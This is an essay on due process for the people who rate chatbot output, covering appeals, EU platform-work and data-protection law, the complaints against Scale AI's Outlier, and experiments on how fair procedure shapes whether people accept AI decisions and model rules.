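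Many rejections also share a cause. If a company rejects 200 tasks for the same reason, $600 is at stake, and a single review is worth $45.

The chance of finding a mistake depends on who appeals. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) ran a four-month randomised experiment in a Reddit community of over 29 million users. Some people who appealed against a ban went through the usual process, while others first had to answer questions about their behaviour and the community's rules. About 70 percent of the second group gave up before their appeals reached the volunteer moderators, who still granted roughly as many appeals from that group as from the first.

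If a company's raters behaved similarly, 100 appeals, 10 of them good, might shrink to 30 that still included all 10 good ones. The chance that an appealed decision was wrong would rise from 10 to 33 percent, and the value of reviewing a $3 task would rise from $0.23 to $0.75. So a short form asking which guideline the company misapplied would be sensible. But banned Reddit users were not losing wages, and similar totals don't prove that nobody with a good case gave up. A long form would be especially hard for raters who work in a second language, and they would fill it in without pay.

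Reviewers can also wrongly reverse sound removals. If 90 percent of removals are sound, reviewers reverse 2 percent of those, and each careless rater who returns costs the company $400, the average loss is 0.90 × 0.02 × $400, or $7.20 per review. That still leaves a benefit of nearly $53 for each removal. Powell also warned that the cost of protecting undeserving people may come out of the pockets of deserving ones. That would happen here if a company cut raters' pay to fund appeals. However, the formula counts only what the rater loses and leaves out the company's own interest in accurate data.

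The reasons for letting Eldridge wait are weaker for many raters. The Court assumed that he might have other resources and knew that he could recover every missed payment. A quarter of the people in the union survey relied on public assistance, and most of those suspended were unpaid. Another worker in the union's report described someone whose account held nearly $1,000 when a platform suspended it, and who got the account back two years later. Unless a company pays for lost work after a successful appeal, it should finish at least a basic review before removing anyone.

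Companies could also mislead people with their appeal statistics. In *Mathews*, the parties gave reversal rates for the agency's decisions as high as 58.6 percent and as low as 3.3 percent, because the higher figure counted only decisions that people had appealed at a late stage and the lower one counted all terminations. Suppose a company rejects 1,000 tasks, receives 50 appeals and reverses 30 decisions. It could report that it got only 3 percent of rejections wrong, although 60 percent of the appeals succeeded. Nobody would know how many of the other 950 rejections were mistaken unless the company estimated it by reviewing a random sample of them.

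### What the calculation leaves out

Soon after the ruling, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the three-factor test concentrates on technique and neglects the values that due process is supposed to serve. One of those values is dignity, the subject of a later article by Mashaw. The formula counts a mistaken rejection as a loss of $3. But a company that rejects careful work as "low quality" also accuses the rater of carelessness, and if it gives no reason, the rater has no way to answer.

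A defender of the formula could include lost dignity in the cost of a mistake, for example by pricing an unexplained accusation at $5. Any such price would be arbitrary, and a company setting its own would have an incentive to set it low. Dignity also matters when the decision is right. A rater who did misread the instructions still has good reason to want to know what went wrong, but explaining it has no value in the formula because the decision was already correct.

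A better solution is to guarantee every rater a truthful, specific reason and a way to reply, and to use the formula only to decide how much more to offer. This needn't be expensive. If a reviewer paid $30 an hour takes five seconds to select the guideline that a rating broke, the explanation costs about four cents. Replies can go into a queue that a person checks for patterns.

*Mathews* supports such a minimum. Eldridge had already received a letter, reasons and a chance to respond, and the dispute was over whether he should also have a hearing before his benefits ended. The opinion describes the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it". The ruling therefore doesn't support a company that cites the cost of review as grounds for giving no explanation.

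### Whether review corrects mistakes

The figure of three quarters in the example is probably too high unless the company designs its reviews well. Two studies of US government agencies show how much the design matters.

Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) reports a randomised trial among food safety inspectors in King County, Washington. Half of the inspectors took part in peer review. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, and each scored the same conditions separately. At weekly meetings, they then discussed the rules that had caused the most confusion.

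The paired inspectors disagreed about 60 percent of the time, even when inspecting the same kitchen. When inspecting alone, the peer review group recorded 17 to 19 percent more violations than the comparison group. Ho attributes the increase to inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, so the group's standards also became more consistent. Staff had feared that the process would cause resentment, but many said they had learned from it, and the county made it permanent.

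The trial measured the inspectors' consistency but not their accuracy, because nobody had an independent list of the true violations. The inspectors also became stricter overall. A company that copied the method to check its rejections might therefore treat raters more equally but reject more of their work. That could be an improvement for factual items and clear guidelines, but when the items are jokes, managers who learned to agree with one another might reject dissenting ratings more reliably. The discussions should therefore cover whether a rating broke the instructions, not whether the managers share the rater's opinion.

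The second study is less encouraging. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over benefits for former members of the US armed forces, had experienced lawyers check a random sample of its draft decisions for legal errors. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues used more than 500,000 cases to compare checked decisions with unchecked ones. The checked decisions fared no better when veterans appealed to the courts. Because the board chose the cases at random, the comparison is strong evidence that the programme did not work.

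Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, think the programme's design probably caused the failure. The board used the same checks to correct errors and to measure its own accuracy, so every error that the lawyers recorded made the board look worse. The board told Congress for over a decade that its decisions were 91 to 95 percent accurate, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. But when veterans appealed decisions in which the lawyers had found no error, nearly three quarters of the cases came back to the board. This makes the board's figure very hard to believe, although it doesn't mean that three quarters of all the approved decisions were wrong, because veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

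A contractor that sells ratings to an AI developer and reports its own accuracy has a similar conflict of interest, because each successful appeal is evidence that its quality checks are faulty. The developer could reduce the problem by having someone else review a random sample of rejections, and by treating reversals as information about the gold questions and guidelines rather than counting them against the contractor.

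### What an appeal does for the person who makes it

The best direct test of whether an appeal can make people feel fairly treated, even if it corrects nothing, comes from social media. In a large online experiment on automated decisions to remove content, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, compared several ways of appealing with having no appeal. None of the designs made people think the decisions were fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control.

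The social media experiment is good evidence that an appeal form by itself does little for perceived fairness. This seems to conflict with the 1990 goal-setting experiment, in which students valued a say even when it came too late to change anything. One difference is that the students dealt with an experimenter in person. Atreja and colleagues point out that people in the social media experiment responded to imagined scenarios, and that their appeals could never change the unfavourable result. The experiment therefore cannot show how raters would react if appeals sometimes succeeded and they got their money back.

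Vaccaro and colleagues found that people who appealed moderation decisions challenged the decision, the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system. Raters would probably do the same. A rater who appeals a decision about one joke may object to the model joking about religion at all. A reviewer who can only restore $3 should pass that objection to whoever writes the instructions.

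An appeal can also harm the person who makes it. In *The Modern Grievance Procedure in the United States* (1988), David Lewin and Richard Peterson compared employees who had filed formal grievances with colleagues who had not. The two groups had looked similar beforehand, but after the cases ended, the people who had filed tended to receive lower performance ratings and fewer promotions, and were more likely to leave. Retaliation is one explanation, but filing may also have discouraged people or led managers to watch them more closely.

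Those employees belonged to unions, which offered some protection. A platform can stop sending a rater work without telling anyone, so retaliation would be easier and harder to prove. The people who assign work and set quality scores should not be able to see who has appealed. The company should also compare the hours and scores of raters who appeal with those of similar raters who don't. If raters who appeal then get fewer hours or lower scores, others will have good reason not to appeal, and a low number of appeals will be weak evidence that the company's decisions are fair.

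### When a company withholds its reasons

Giving raters reasons for a decision can help them cheat. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, describes an internal document for people who review contractors' work on OpenAI projects. Contractors may not use AI to do this work, and companies have dismissed some who did. The document instructs reviewers, "Do not tell evaluators [raters] why you suspect AI," and explains that raters can hide AI use more easily if they know what reviewers look for.

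This reason is serious because a company that pays for human judgment doesn't get it if a chatbot writes the answers, and raters can easily remove the clues once they know them. Cox reports that reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. A rater who learned this could ask the chatbot to avoid dashes and then wait ten minutes before submitting. The document also sensibly bans AI detection tools as unreliable and requires reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue.

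But an overall pattern is hard to rebut, especially if nobody will describe it. Some people write repetitively because they are working in a second language or following a template, and others work quickly because they have done hundreds of similar items. One contractor told Cox that people often post examples in chat channels to ask whether the text is AI, and that the answer is usually yes. This suggests that colleagues often agree, but it doesn't show that they are right.

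Suppose a project has 10,000 raters and 5 percent of them use AI. If reviewers suspect 80 percent of those 500 people and 3 percent of the other 9,500, they will suspect 400 guilty raters and 285 innocent ones, so about 42 percent of the suspects will be innocent. A review might clear three quarters of the innocent suspects if they can see and answer the evidence, but only a quarter if they have to guess what they are accused of. Withholding the reasons would then remove about 143 more innocent people from the project. If each lost $800, they would lose roughly $114,000 in total.

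Full disclosure also has a drawback, since it could help raters who use AI avoid detection. If reviewers caught 60 percent of them instead of 80 percent, another 100 would escape. All these numbers are invented, but a company would need to estimate the real ones before it could justify secrecy. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker interviewed for the union's report, had heard a similar argument, that explaining suspensions would help scammers. She replied that a platform should not punish good people to punish bad ones, and that workers deserve to know why they are losing their livelihood.

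A termination letter that one contractor showed to Cox referred to the "authenticity" of their work. If a company mentions only "authenticity" when it removes a rater who often disagrees with the majority, that rater can't tell whether the real reason was suspected AI use or the disagreement. Other raters can't tell either, and may start giving safer answers.

The stated reason for secrecy applies to the clues that suggested AI use, but not to the accusation or the work in question. A company could tell a rater, "We believe AI wrote your explanations for these six items," without revealing those clues. The rater could then send drafts or explain the six ratings on a short call. Someone who had done the work would usually find that easier than someone who had not, though the reviewer would need to allow for nerves and language difficulties. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox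 interviewed, says it removes people immediately once it has confirmed AI use. It could follow that policy and still hear from the rater first, if it considered the reply before confirming AI use.

If a rater disputes the clues themselves, someone else could examine them. There is a precedent in *Mathews*. Eldridge and other claimants could not read the medical reports in their own files, but any representative they chose could, even a friend. Powell called this a "curious limitation". Letting a rater's friend see a list of clues would be risky, but a worker organisation or an independent ombudsperson could see them under a confidentiality agreement and argue the rater's case.

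The company should also test how often its reviewers wrongly suspect people of using AI. It could have some people write explanations under observation and mix these in with the ordinary work that reviewers check. If false suspicions are rare, the company has some justification for not disclosing the clues its reviewers use. If they are common, it should stop removing people based on those clues.

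## What the law requires when a rater is rejected or removed

Some raters who are rejected or removed have a legal right to an explanation and a review. Raters who work in the European Union have the strongest rights. A self-employed rater in the United States often has little legal protection beyond a contract that the company wrote.

### Which raters the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that organise paid work online at a client's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its preamble mentions platforms that split jobs such as tagging into small online tasks, although public debate has focused on delivery riders and taxi drivers. The directive almost certainly covers a platform that pays people to compare chatbot answers and automatically scores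 their work on gold questions.

The directive covers a rater in Vienna who works for a Californian platform, but not one in Nairobi who does the same tasks for the same platform. Raters who work through a subcontractor must get the same protection as those with a direct contract.

Self-employed raters have the same rights to information, reasons and review as employees. Only employees are covered by the directive's health and safety protections and have the right to be consulted about new monitoring systems. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a rater's work, courts must presume that the rater is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. National law determines how much control is enough. Detailed guidelines and compulsory tests look like evidence of control, so a platform may find it harder to call raters self-employed if it hires them to apply the designers'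 judgment rather than to give their own opinions.

### Reasons, review and a human decision

Platforms must tell each rater, by the rater's first working day, which main factors their automated systems use and how much each one counts. If disagreeing with other raters lowers a rater's score, platforms presumably must disclose that. They must give applicants similar information before selection starts. The directive does not require platforms to reveal the gold answers.

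When a platform makes a decision with the help of an automated system, the rater can ask for an explanation and discuss the decision with a contact person who has the training and authority to handle it. The rater can also request a review, and the platform must give a specific written reply within two weeks. The rules apply roughly as follows to the four decisions that raters are most likely to contest.

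| Decision | Must a person make it? | Must the platform give written reasons? | Can the rater request a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of a gold answer | No | No | Only of a decision that relies on it |
| Refusal to pay for a task | No | Yes, by the day it takes effect | Yes |
| Low quality score that closes off some tasks | Probably | Probably, by the day it takes effect | Yes |
| Suspension or removal | Yes | Yes, by the day it takes effect | Yes |

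The third row depends on the preamble, which counts any limit on access to assignments as a restriction of the account. Only a human may decide to restrict an account, so many platforms could easily break this rule without noticing, for instance by automatically locking raters out of better-paid tasks when their scores drop.

The directive's rules on correcting mistakes are weaker. A platform must reverse a decision that infringes the rater's rights, or pay compensation if it can't. The preamble's examples of these rights are labour rights, protection from discrimination and data protection. A rater who did a task properly and received no pay can probably also rely on the contract. But if the dispute is over a debatable gold answer, the platform may only have to explain in writing why it is keeping the score.

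The deadline for corrections is also oddly drafted. Read literally, the text gives the platform two weeks from its original decision to correct it, but two weeks from the rater's request to reply. If a rater asks for a review on day ten, the deadline for correcting the decision passes before the deadline for replying.

If software helped to flag a rater for using AI, a letter that mentions only the "authenticity" of the work would probably be too vague to count as a statement of reasons. The directive doesn't clearly require the platform to reveal every clue, but a court can order it to disclose confidential evidence under suitable protection. Raters are also protected from retaliation. In most proceedings, if a rater loses an account after requesting a review and can show facts that suggest the two are connected, the platform has to prove it had another reason.

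### Where the directive is in force

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to an EUobserver count reported on the Hungarian news site 444 in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) wrote in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

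These delays matter to raters because an EU directive generally creates no duties for a private company until a country turns it into national law. A rater in Milan should now be able to demand a reply within two weeks, while one in Berlin has to rely on older laws. German courts must interpret those laws in line with the directive as far as they can, and the EU's Court of Justice could eventually fine Germany for being late, but neither guarantees the rater a reply.

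### Data protection rights

One of those older laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly throughout the EU since 2018. Under Article 15, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests.

A rater's personal data probably include their ratings and any reviewers' comments on them. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. It added that the right to correct inaccurate data does not let a candidate fix wrong answers. By the same reasoning, a rater could use Article 15 to find out which gold questions counted against them, unless the company has good grounds to keep those secret, but couldn't use the GDPR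 to have a different answer accepted.

Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Removing a rater from their main source of income would very likely count as significant, but rejecting a single $3 task probably would not.

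The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the software recommends, but European courts have narrowed it. In a 2023 case brought by Uber drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of the company's dismissals was little more than symbolic. The same year, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA*, a case about credit scores, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A contractor that calculates raters' quality scores could therefore have duties under Article 22 even if the AI developer makes the final decision to remove a rater.

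Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. GDPR fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, and the same ceiling applies to violations of the directive's rules on automated systems.

### The complaints against Outlier

A current dispute may show how regulators apply these rules to AI training. On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, the American company that runs the rating platform Outlier. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb says the platform has over 900,000 freelancers and accuses the company of invasive tracking and compulsory biometric checks.

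Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) summarises a report by Reuters, which saw the complaints. According to the complaints, up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, and the platform records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris research group that worked with noyb, found that the recording is enough to reconstruct a whole work session as a video. noyb wants regulators to fine Scale and examine how Outlier assigns tasks.

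The complaints also allege that Scale failed to answer requests for data, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). This may be the most important allegation for a rater who has lost work, because a data request is one of the few ways to find out what the company recorded and why it acted.

Scale rejected the allegations on 28 October. The company says it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, according to Reuters, as cited in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). As of early November, no regulator had found that Scale had broken the law.

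Scale's point about consent looks weak. According to the preamble to the Platform Work Directive, platforms should not use consent as their legal basis for processing workers' data, because people often can't refuse a platform's terms without harming their position. Scale may have other grounds, such as preventing fraud. The directive also allows a platform to check a person's face against data that person provided earlier, if the check complies with the GDPR. Regulators may therefore accept some identity checks but object to how often Scale repeats them or how closely it records people's work.

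### A global treaty that is not yet in force

Many raters live outside the EU, and an international treaty may eventually help them. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty on platform work, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for such work.

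The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work and applies to self-employed people as well as employees. A country may exclude limited categories of workers or platforms. If an automated system generates a significant decision that harms a person's access to work, they can request a written explanation, and if they lose pay or their account, they can also request a review, "as appropriate". Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement".

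These terms are much looser than the EU's. The convention sets no fixed deadline for a reply and does not require a human to decide whether to remove someone. It takes effect 12 months after two countries have ratified it, so June 2027 is the earliest it could bind anyone, and it will bind only countries that ratify it.

### The United States and the Houston teachers

The due process right in *Mathews v. Eldridge* binds only governments, so American raters rely mainly on employment and contract law. Employment laws mostly protect employees, but rating platforms usually hire people as independent contractors. A contractor can sue for breach of contract, but the contract often lets the platform reject work or close an account, and few people would hire a lawyer over a $3 task. State laws fill some of the gaps. In California, for example, contractors can ask large businesses for the personal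 data those businesses hold about them.

Mistaken removals seem to be common in other kinds of platform work. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. That would mean roughly one in seven respondents had lost access to work without doing anything wrong.

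*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) shows what due process can require when a public employer scores its workers with a secret formula. The district rated teachers by how much their students' test results improved, and a teacher could lose their job over a low score. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a formula it kept secret. Teachers couldn't check their own scores, and their expert couldn't reproduce them even with more information than any individual teacher would get.

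The judge let the teachers' procedural claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The judge rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all. SAS could keep its formula secret, but the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The teachers therefore succeeded because they could not check their scores, without having to prove that the scores were wrong.

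The district had also admitted that correcting one teacher's score would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores. Methods that estimate each rater's reliability by comparing everyone's answers have the same problem, because correcting one rating can change the weight given to other raters' answers, even if those raters never complained.

The ruling applies to raters only by analogy. The teachers had a government employer and a legally protected interest in their jobs, while most raters have neither. The ruling also came from a single trial court, so other courts need not follow it. A company could still adopt the judge's solution voluntarily by keeping its scoring formula secret but not using scores that raters can't check as grounds for removing them.

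### Whether any law protects the dissent itself

Suppose one of the 40 raters who disliked the cutting joke works in Milan, fails the screening test and loses their account. The rater requests a review and wins reinstatement and back pay. The platform has met its obligations under the directive, even if the AI developer still trains its model on the majority's rating. The GDPR might entitle the rater to a copy of the dissenting rating, but neither the GDPR nor the ILO convention requires anyone to use it.

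Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, on data governance, comes closest to regulating the training data. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to manage how they label, clean and aggregate their data, and to examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination. These obligations have yet to take effect, and they would not normally cover a chatbot that tells jokes.

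Even for high-risk systems, Article 10 sets no rule for handling disagreement. Developers must make their data sufficiently representative, particularly of the people they intend the system to be used on, but those people need not do the rating. The data must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible". A careless developer could take that as a reason to delete minority ratings, although a genuine difference of opinion is not an error. Developers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, must document where their training data came from and how they selected and filtered it. This could help regulators discover that a developer had discarded dissenting ratings, but the requirement would not oblige the developer to restore them.

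The law can make dissent harder to protect. A company can't easily tell whether its screening test removes members of a religious minority unless it knows raters' religions. But the Platform Work Directive bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to infer workers' religion, ethnicity or political opinions, and the GDPR tightly restricts the use of such information even when people volunteer it. These sensible protections against discrimination complicate any plan to guarantee a group's ratings a certain weight. A company might do better to have a polling organisation recruit a separate sample for contested items, because people can consent more freely when they can decline a question without risking their work.

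## Whether fair procedure makes people accept the model

The law can make a company treat its raters fairly without the public hearing about it. Most users of a chatbot see only its answers, and most members of the religious community in the joke example will never see the joke. A fairer training process might lead people to accept the model by producing better answers. Otherwise, it can affect their opinion of the model only if they know and care how the company made it.

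Researchers have tested how much people care about fair procedure when algorithms award qualifications, divide goods, assess loans or moderate social media. None of the experiments below concerned how a developer chose a language model's values, so applying their results to chatbots takes some guesswork.

### Good results, explanations and control

For *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told 579 Mechanical Turk workers about an algorithm that awarded a qualification for better-paid tasks. The descriptions varied in who had built the algorithm, how much the organisation published about it, whether it used machine learning or experts' rules, whether staff reviewed its decisions, and whether it made more errors for some groups than for others. The researchers then told each worker whether they had passed, a result they had assigned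 at random.

Failing lowered workers' ratings of the algorithm's fairness by 1.03 points on a 7-point scale. Learning that the algorithm was much less accurate for some groups lowered ratings by only 0.40 points. Details of how the organisation had built and used the algorithm explained less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because workers had to pass a quiz on the description.

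Openness did matter when error rates were biased. The bias did about half a point more damage when the organisation published details of the algorithm than when it published nothing. That reaction seems reasonable, but it gives a company with a biased algorithm a reason to keep the details secret.

Getting a welcome answer is the chatbot user's equivalent of passing. This evidence suggests that a paragraph about a representative panel of raters would do little to placate someone whose request the model has just refused.

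People may respond more to control over a result than to information about it. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), 71 people in 23 groups used an algorithm to divide snacks and drinks that they could take home. They rated the fairness of the result three times: when they first saw it, after an explanation of the algorithm and everyone's preferences, and after the group had discussed the division and had a chance to change it. The following ratings, out of 7, combine the published averages for people who were initially satisfied and those who were initially dissatisfied.

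| | First result | After the explanation | After discussion and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Whole group's division | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

The explanation reassured some people and upset others. People who had thought their share was fair became less sure, often because they learned they had done much better or worse than someone else. Being able to change the division raised ratings, although only 22 percent of the groups changed anything. Many people tried alternatives and found none better. Others valued hearing why someone wanted an item, such as a snack for a flight.

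Every group went through the stages in the same order, and control always came with discussion, so the discussion may explain much of the effect. These groups also had real power over a small decision that affected only them. Chatbot users can adjust the model's tone, but they can't renegotiate its rules with millions of other users.

A company can more easily offer an explanation or an appeal. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had turned down. Everyone read about a rejection, so a better outcome couldn't explain any difference in ratings between versions of the story. Explaining the decision improved ratings of the information Kim received, and letting Kim contest it improved ratings of the procedure. Ratings of the procedure predicted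 ratings of overall fairness better than ratings of the information did.

This is more encouraging than the social media experiment, in which no form of appeal made decisions seem fairer. But even when Kim could contest the decision and send new information, people tended to disagree that Kim had a voice in the process. Their average answer was −0.81 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.84 when Kim had no appeal. People seem to notice that an appeal lets someone challenge a decision only after the bank has settled the criteria.

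Having a bank employee check the cases the algorithm was unsure about made no detectable difference. But human involvement did matter in a larger study of government decisions. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) surveyed 1,598 people about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. People thought the procedure fairest when an official used a machine's prediction as one piece of information, and least fair when the machine decided alone. Their ratings fell in between when an official worked without a machine or usually just followed the prediction.

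The bank employee's smaller role may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. If the government results carry over to AI training, the public would prefer a developer whose staff weigh an AI rater's verdicts over one whose staff merely approve them. Outsiders would struggle to tell which a company was doing.

### Experts, juries and the head of the company

Content moderation is a closer comparison, because platforms, like AI developers, set rules about speech for people who disagree. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 US Facebook users real posts that had divided people in an earlier survey. The researchers randomly varied whether the platform had supposedly removed each post and who had decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users.

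Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher on perceived legitimacy than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, on a scale with a 20-point range. The researchers had expected the jury to score highest because it was independent of the company and represented its users. Many participants worried that jurors would impose their own opinions.

Agreement with the decision affected ratings far more than who made it. Ratings differed by about 7.4 points between people who most agreed and those who most disagreed. Some of this difference is built into the scale, because one of its five questions asked about satisfaction with the decision, but Pan and colleagues found similar patterns when they analysed the questions separately.

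A better process also did not noticeably soften disagreement. People who opposed a decision rated it lower by about the same amount regardless of who had made it. This is unexpected given workplace research, which finds that procedure matters most when the outcome is bad. But the experiment had only 93 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans to rate the legitimacy of various bodies that might decide whether a post was harmfully misleading. To control for the influence of outcomes, the study asked participants to suppose that they disagreed with the decision. These are the average ratings out of 7.

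| Who decides | Rating |
|---|---|
| 30 people from a nationally representative pool, who pass a knowledge test and discuss the post | 4.21 |
| 3 experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
| 3 members of the public, balanced by political views | 3.61 |
| 3 people from a nationally representative pool | 3.45 |
| 3 users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
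| A coin flip | 2.78 |

At the bottom of the table, people regarded a decision by the head of a social media company as about as legitimate as a coin toss, which should probably make an AI developer's leadership uncomfortable. At the top, a well-designed panel of ordinary people scored as well as the experts, which suggests a remedy that a developer could afford. Republicans preferred the best lay juries to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts.

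The features that raised these ratings can conflict with protecting dissent. A knowledge test makes a jury look more competent, but a test with contested questions may remove a minority, and discussion can push dissenters towards the majority. Enlarging a jury from 30 to 3,000 people did not make it seem any more legitimate, although the larger jury would represent the public much better. If 60 percent of the public prefer the cutting joke, a majority of a random panel of 30 will prefer the gentle one about one time in ten, but a majority of a panel of 3,000 almost never would.

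Martel and colleagues didn't show participants any actual decisions. Someone who accepts in the abstract that a jury may overrule them could feel differently when the jury approves a joke about their religion.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

Some AI developers have asked the public directly what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for an experimental model, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a fuller exercise on the Model Spec, the company's public document on how it wants its models to behave.

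About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They didn't read the Spec. Each person looked at 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec.

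The participants agreed with the ranking model about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it appears, because the model had already been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect similarities between the participants and the people whose preferences the model was trained on.

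OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) says the changes included the guidelines on political content. OpenAI was less willing to change rules that rank high in the Spec's hierarchy, especially platform-wide ones.

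OpenAI was cautious partly because some dangers don't show up when people rank single answers. A permissive rule might look harmless in one conversation but allow someone to manipulate voters on a large scale. Participants had also judged answers without weighing competing principles, for example by ranking erotica without considering children's safety. These worries are sensible but stem partly from the design of the consultation. OpenAI could have described the risks to participants and asked them again. It did not check its final proposals with them either.

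In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. OpenAI chose the requests, wrote or generated the answers, and kept the final decision. It was open about this and published the data, so it largely avoided misattribution, the fault of crediting the public with the company's own decisions. It also conceded that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

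OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's ways of taking public feedback. The 2025 exercise measured which answers people preferred, but not whether being consulted, or hearing that others had been, made anyone more willing to accept rules they disliked.

### Feeling heard without having power

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword because a hearing that helps people accept a loss can also take the place of real influence. The public faces this risk as much as raters do.

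The snack experiment shows how easily this could happen. Eighteen of the 23 groups left the algorithm's division alone and still rated it fairer afterward. If the software had secretly ignored any changes, those 18 groups would have had the same experience and presumably given the same ratings. Lee and colleagues warn that interactive tools can create an illusion of fairness. They also found that people who understood the algorithm blamed it less for bad results, with one participant saying, "If you feel it's unfair, that's your fault."

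A developer could do something similar by publicising a panel whose verdicts it was free to ignore. This would mislead people, and those who believed the panel controlled the model would have less reason to demand regulation or to support a rival developer that would give the public more say.

For ordinary users, however, a related worry may be more pressing than MacCoun's. The experiments by Wang and Pan suggest that people judge a system mostly by whether it gives them what they want. If so, a company can win approval more easily by giving each user agreeable answers than by staging a consultation. Matching jokes to users' tastes might please all 100 raters, for example, but the community in the joke would still have no say. An outsider could learn almost nothing from high approval ratings about whether the company had treated anyone fairly.

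### When a fair process produces a bad rule

Giving the public real power would not guarantee good results either. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should not align AI to people's combined preferences, however fairly they combine them. If participants hold harmful values, they may endorse those values even in a fair negotiation. Where most people regard bribery as normal, for example, a representative panel might want a chatbot to help arrange bribes.

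They propose minimum standards that no vote can remove. A model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and respectful of the law. It may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It may not tell a patient a comforting lie, even if the lie would help them stick to a treatment. Beyond these standards, developers can adapt the model to different cultures and values.

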